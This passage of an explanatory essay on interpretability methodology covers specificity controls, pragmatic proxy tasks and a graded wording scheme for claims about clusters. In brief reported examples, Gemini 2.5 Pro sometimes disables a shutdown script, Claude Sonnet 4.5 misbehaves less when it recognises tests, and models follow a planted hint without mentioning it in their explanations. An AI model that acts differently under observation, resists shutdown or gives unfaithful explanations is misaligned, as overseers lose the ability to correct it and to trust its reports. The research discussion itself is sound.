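Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a more specific rule. A researcher who claims that a network uses a certain variable should compare the intervention with a control that goes through the same procedure but contains no information about that variable. Only the excess counts as evidence:

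specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control.

Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made the three main models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation was nevertheless sensitive to which option the expert had named.

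Llama-3.2-3B's internal state predicted the named option accurately (*R*² was about 0.95). Erasing the direction that carried this information changed the start of the explanation by only about 0.28% as much as naming a different option did. This was still a larger change than erasing random directions matched to the natural variation in the states produced, a control that many researchers would have accepted as sufficient.

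Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions with the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. Erasing these control directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The standard requires the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even with the margin of error included, so the result failed.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the intervention swapped the information instead of erasing it. However, swaps along the real direction changed the model's state about three times as much as swaps along the scrambled directions, and about 12 times as much as swaps along the random ones, which could explain their larger effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. Eftekharizadeh also treats failing as only "not established", because the model might use the information through another pathway.

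The effects here are tiny, and the threshold of one half is a choice. Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared. But the basic control is easy to run, and it would work for a neuron that a researcher picked because of a similarity map. The researcher could shuffle which photographs belong to the dog cluster, pick the neuron that best separates the shuffled cluster from the rest, ablate it, and repeat this many times.

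Suppose ablating the original neuron raises the loss on new photographs of dogs by 0.8, and ablating the neurons from the shuffled clusters raises it by 0.5 on average. Then about 63% of the increase comes from ablating the sort of neuron this procedure tends to pick, and only the remaining 0.3 can be attributed to the dog cluster. The researcher should also compare how much activation each ablation removed.

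### The pragmatic reply

These requirements are demanding for someone who only wants a tool that works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes this case in detail and explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal, and starts with the simplest methods that might solve it.

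The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and they only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

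Another reason comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The usual measure of progress was how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but the team found it hard to say how useful a better reconstruction was. It learned more from practical tests, which showed, for example, that classifiers built on autoencoder features mostly didn't handle new kinds of data any better.

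The same post describes a case in which the team didn't need to look inside the model. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This result supports a causal claim about the prompt.

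A similarity map can be useful in the same way. Adam and colleagues found that the loss varies more on mislabelled photographs, so someone cleaning up a dataset could first check the photographs whose loss varies most and count how many wrong labels they find. They don't need to know which components are responsible for the variation.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative about other conditions only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers that fail on new kinds of data.

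The label-checking example has this weakness. The wrong labels in that experiment were random. If an annotator had instead labelled every foxhound as a beagle, the network could have learned this as a rule, and the variance on those photographs might be no higher than usual. Someone who knows why the method works can predict this problem, but knowing only its success rate is not enough.

Sometimes a researcher needs a causal assumption even to say that a method worked. The 8% in the Sonnet test could be how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or the subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects "a core difficulty". Subtracting random directions of the same size would be one control.

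The team knows that proxies can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, for instance that ablating a certain direction will stop a model from refusing. A researcher who writes down a hypothesis about a cluster and then tests it on new photographs would meet this standard, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

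Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether written assumptions help predict where a method will fail. Joshi and colleagues think they do, but concede that testing this in advance is future work and that extensive testing under varied conditions partly serves the same purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position in between. Like the pragmatists, it treats explanations as useful models for prediction and control, but it still asks whether the evidence determines them, because explanations that fit equally well can give different predictions for new data.

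A reasonable compromise is to base the requirements on the intended use. Browsing a map for ideas requires no identification assumptions. Using a tool only in the conditions where it was tested requires few. A company that wants to rely on a map in conditions it can't test, for example to argue that a model has no mechanism for deception, would need nearly all of them.

### Wording for each claim about a cluster

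*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the evidence separately for each type of claim. For the claim that a feature has a role in a mechanism, it rates features being active together as weak evidence and a targeted intervention having the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways. The survey notes that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even if the account of its mechanism is wrong.

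*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, raises the questions of whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific for a behaviour, and whether the finding is stable across random seeds and rephrased inputs.

The same approach works for claims about inputs. Here A and B are two groups of photographs, such as beagles and terriers:

| Claim | Wording allowed | Minimum evidence | Main assumption | Result that would refute it |
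|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-variation | "The losses on A and B vary together under this disturbance" | A correlation on new photographs and fresh draws of the weights, higher than for matched pairs | The draws represent the stated probe distribution | In a longer independent run, A and B correlate no more than matched pairs |
| Training-effect | "Giving A more weight in training lowers the loss on B" | Repeated retraining with more weight on A, compared with an equally large, unrelated reweighting | The runs differ systematically only in which data get more weight | The loss on B falls no more than with the unrelated reweighting |
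| Shared-component | "The answers to A and B both depend on component C" | Ablating C harms both A and B, and more than ablating random components of the same kind | The ablation removes C's normal contribution without otherwise disrupting the network | Ablating C and its backups leaves the loss on A or B unchanged |
| Shared-algorithm | "The answers to A and B fit the same algorithm" | Changing each intermediate state has the effect that the algorithm predicts, on new inputs from both A and B | No rival algorithm predicts the same results | The algorithm predicts the effects for A but not for B |

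Without retraining, a covariance supports only a weaker version of the training-effect claim, which is that we expect giving A more weight in training to lower the loss on B. For the shared-algorithm claim, it is safer to say that the network "fits" a shared algorithm than that it "uses" one, because even very small networks can fit many incompatible algorithms.

Co-variation claims are easy to confuse with shared-algorithm claims. Adam and colleagues call inputs with a high covariance "functionally coupled" and explain that such inputs are sensitive to the same disturbances, which is a co-variation claim. But they also introduce the kernel as a measure of whether a network processes two inputs similarly, which a reader could take for a shared-algorithm claim. Only their discussion of limitations makes clear that they don't mean this.

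A less careful author might write: "The map reveals the circuit that Inception uses to recognise dogs." With the right evidence, the author could replace this with one of the following:

- **Co-variation:** "When we disturb Inception's weights slightly, its losses on photographs of different dog breeds correlate more strongly with each other than with its losses on equally difficult photographs of other things."
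- **Training-effect:** "Adding photographs of terriers to Inception's training set lowers its loss on new photographs of beagles by more than adding the same number of random photographs does."
- **Shared-component:** "Setting the dog-head neuron to its average activation raises Inception's loss on new photographs of both beagles and terriers, and by more than doing the same to random neurons in that layer."
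- **Shared-algorithm:** "Inception's answers for beagles and terriers fit an algorithm that combines head shape with coat texture. Changing the internal state for either feature changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, for both breeds."

Adam and colleagues' ImageNet experiments are directly relevant only to the co-variation sentence. Even for that sentence, they didn't report the comparison needed to support the words "equally difficult".
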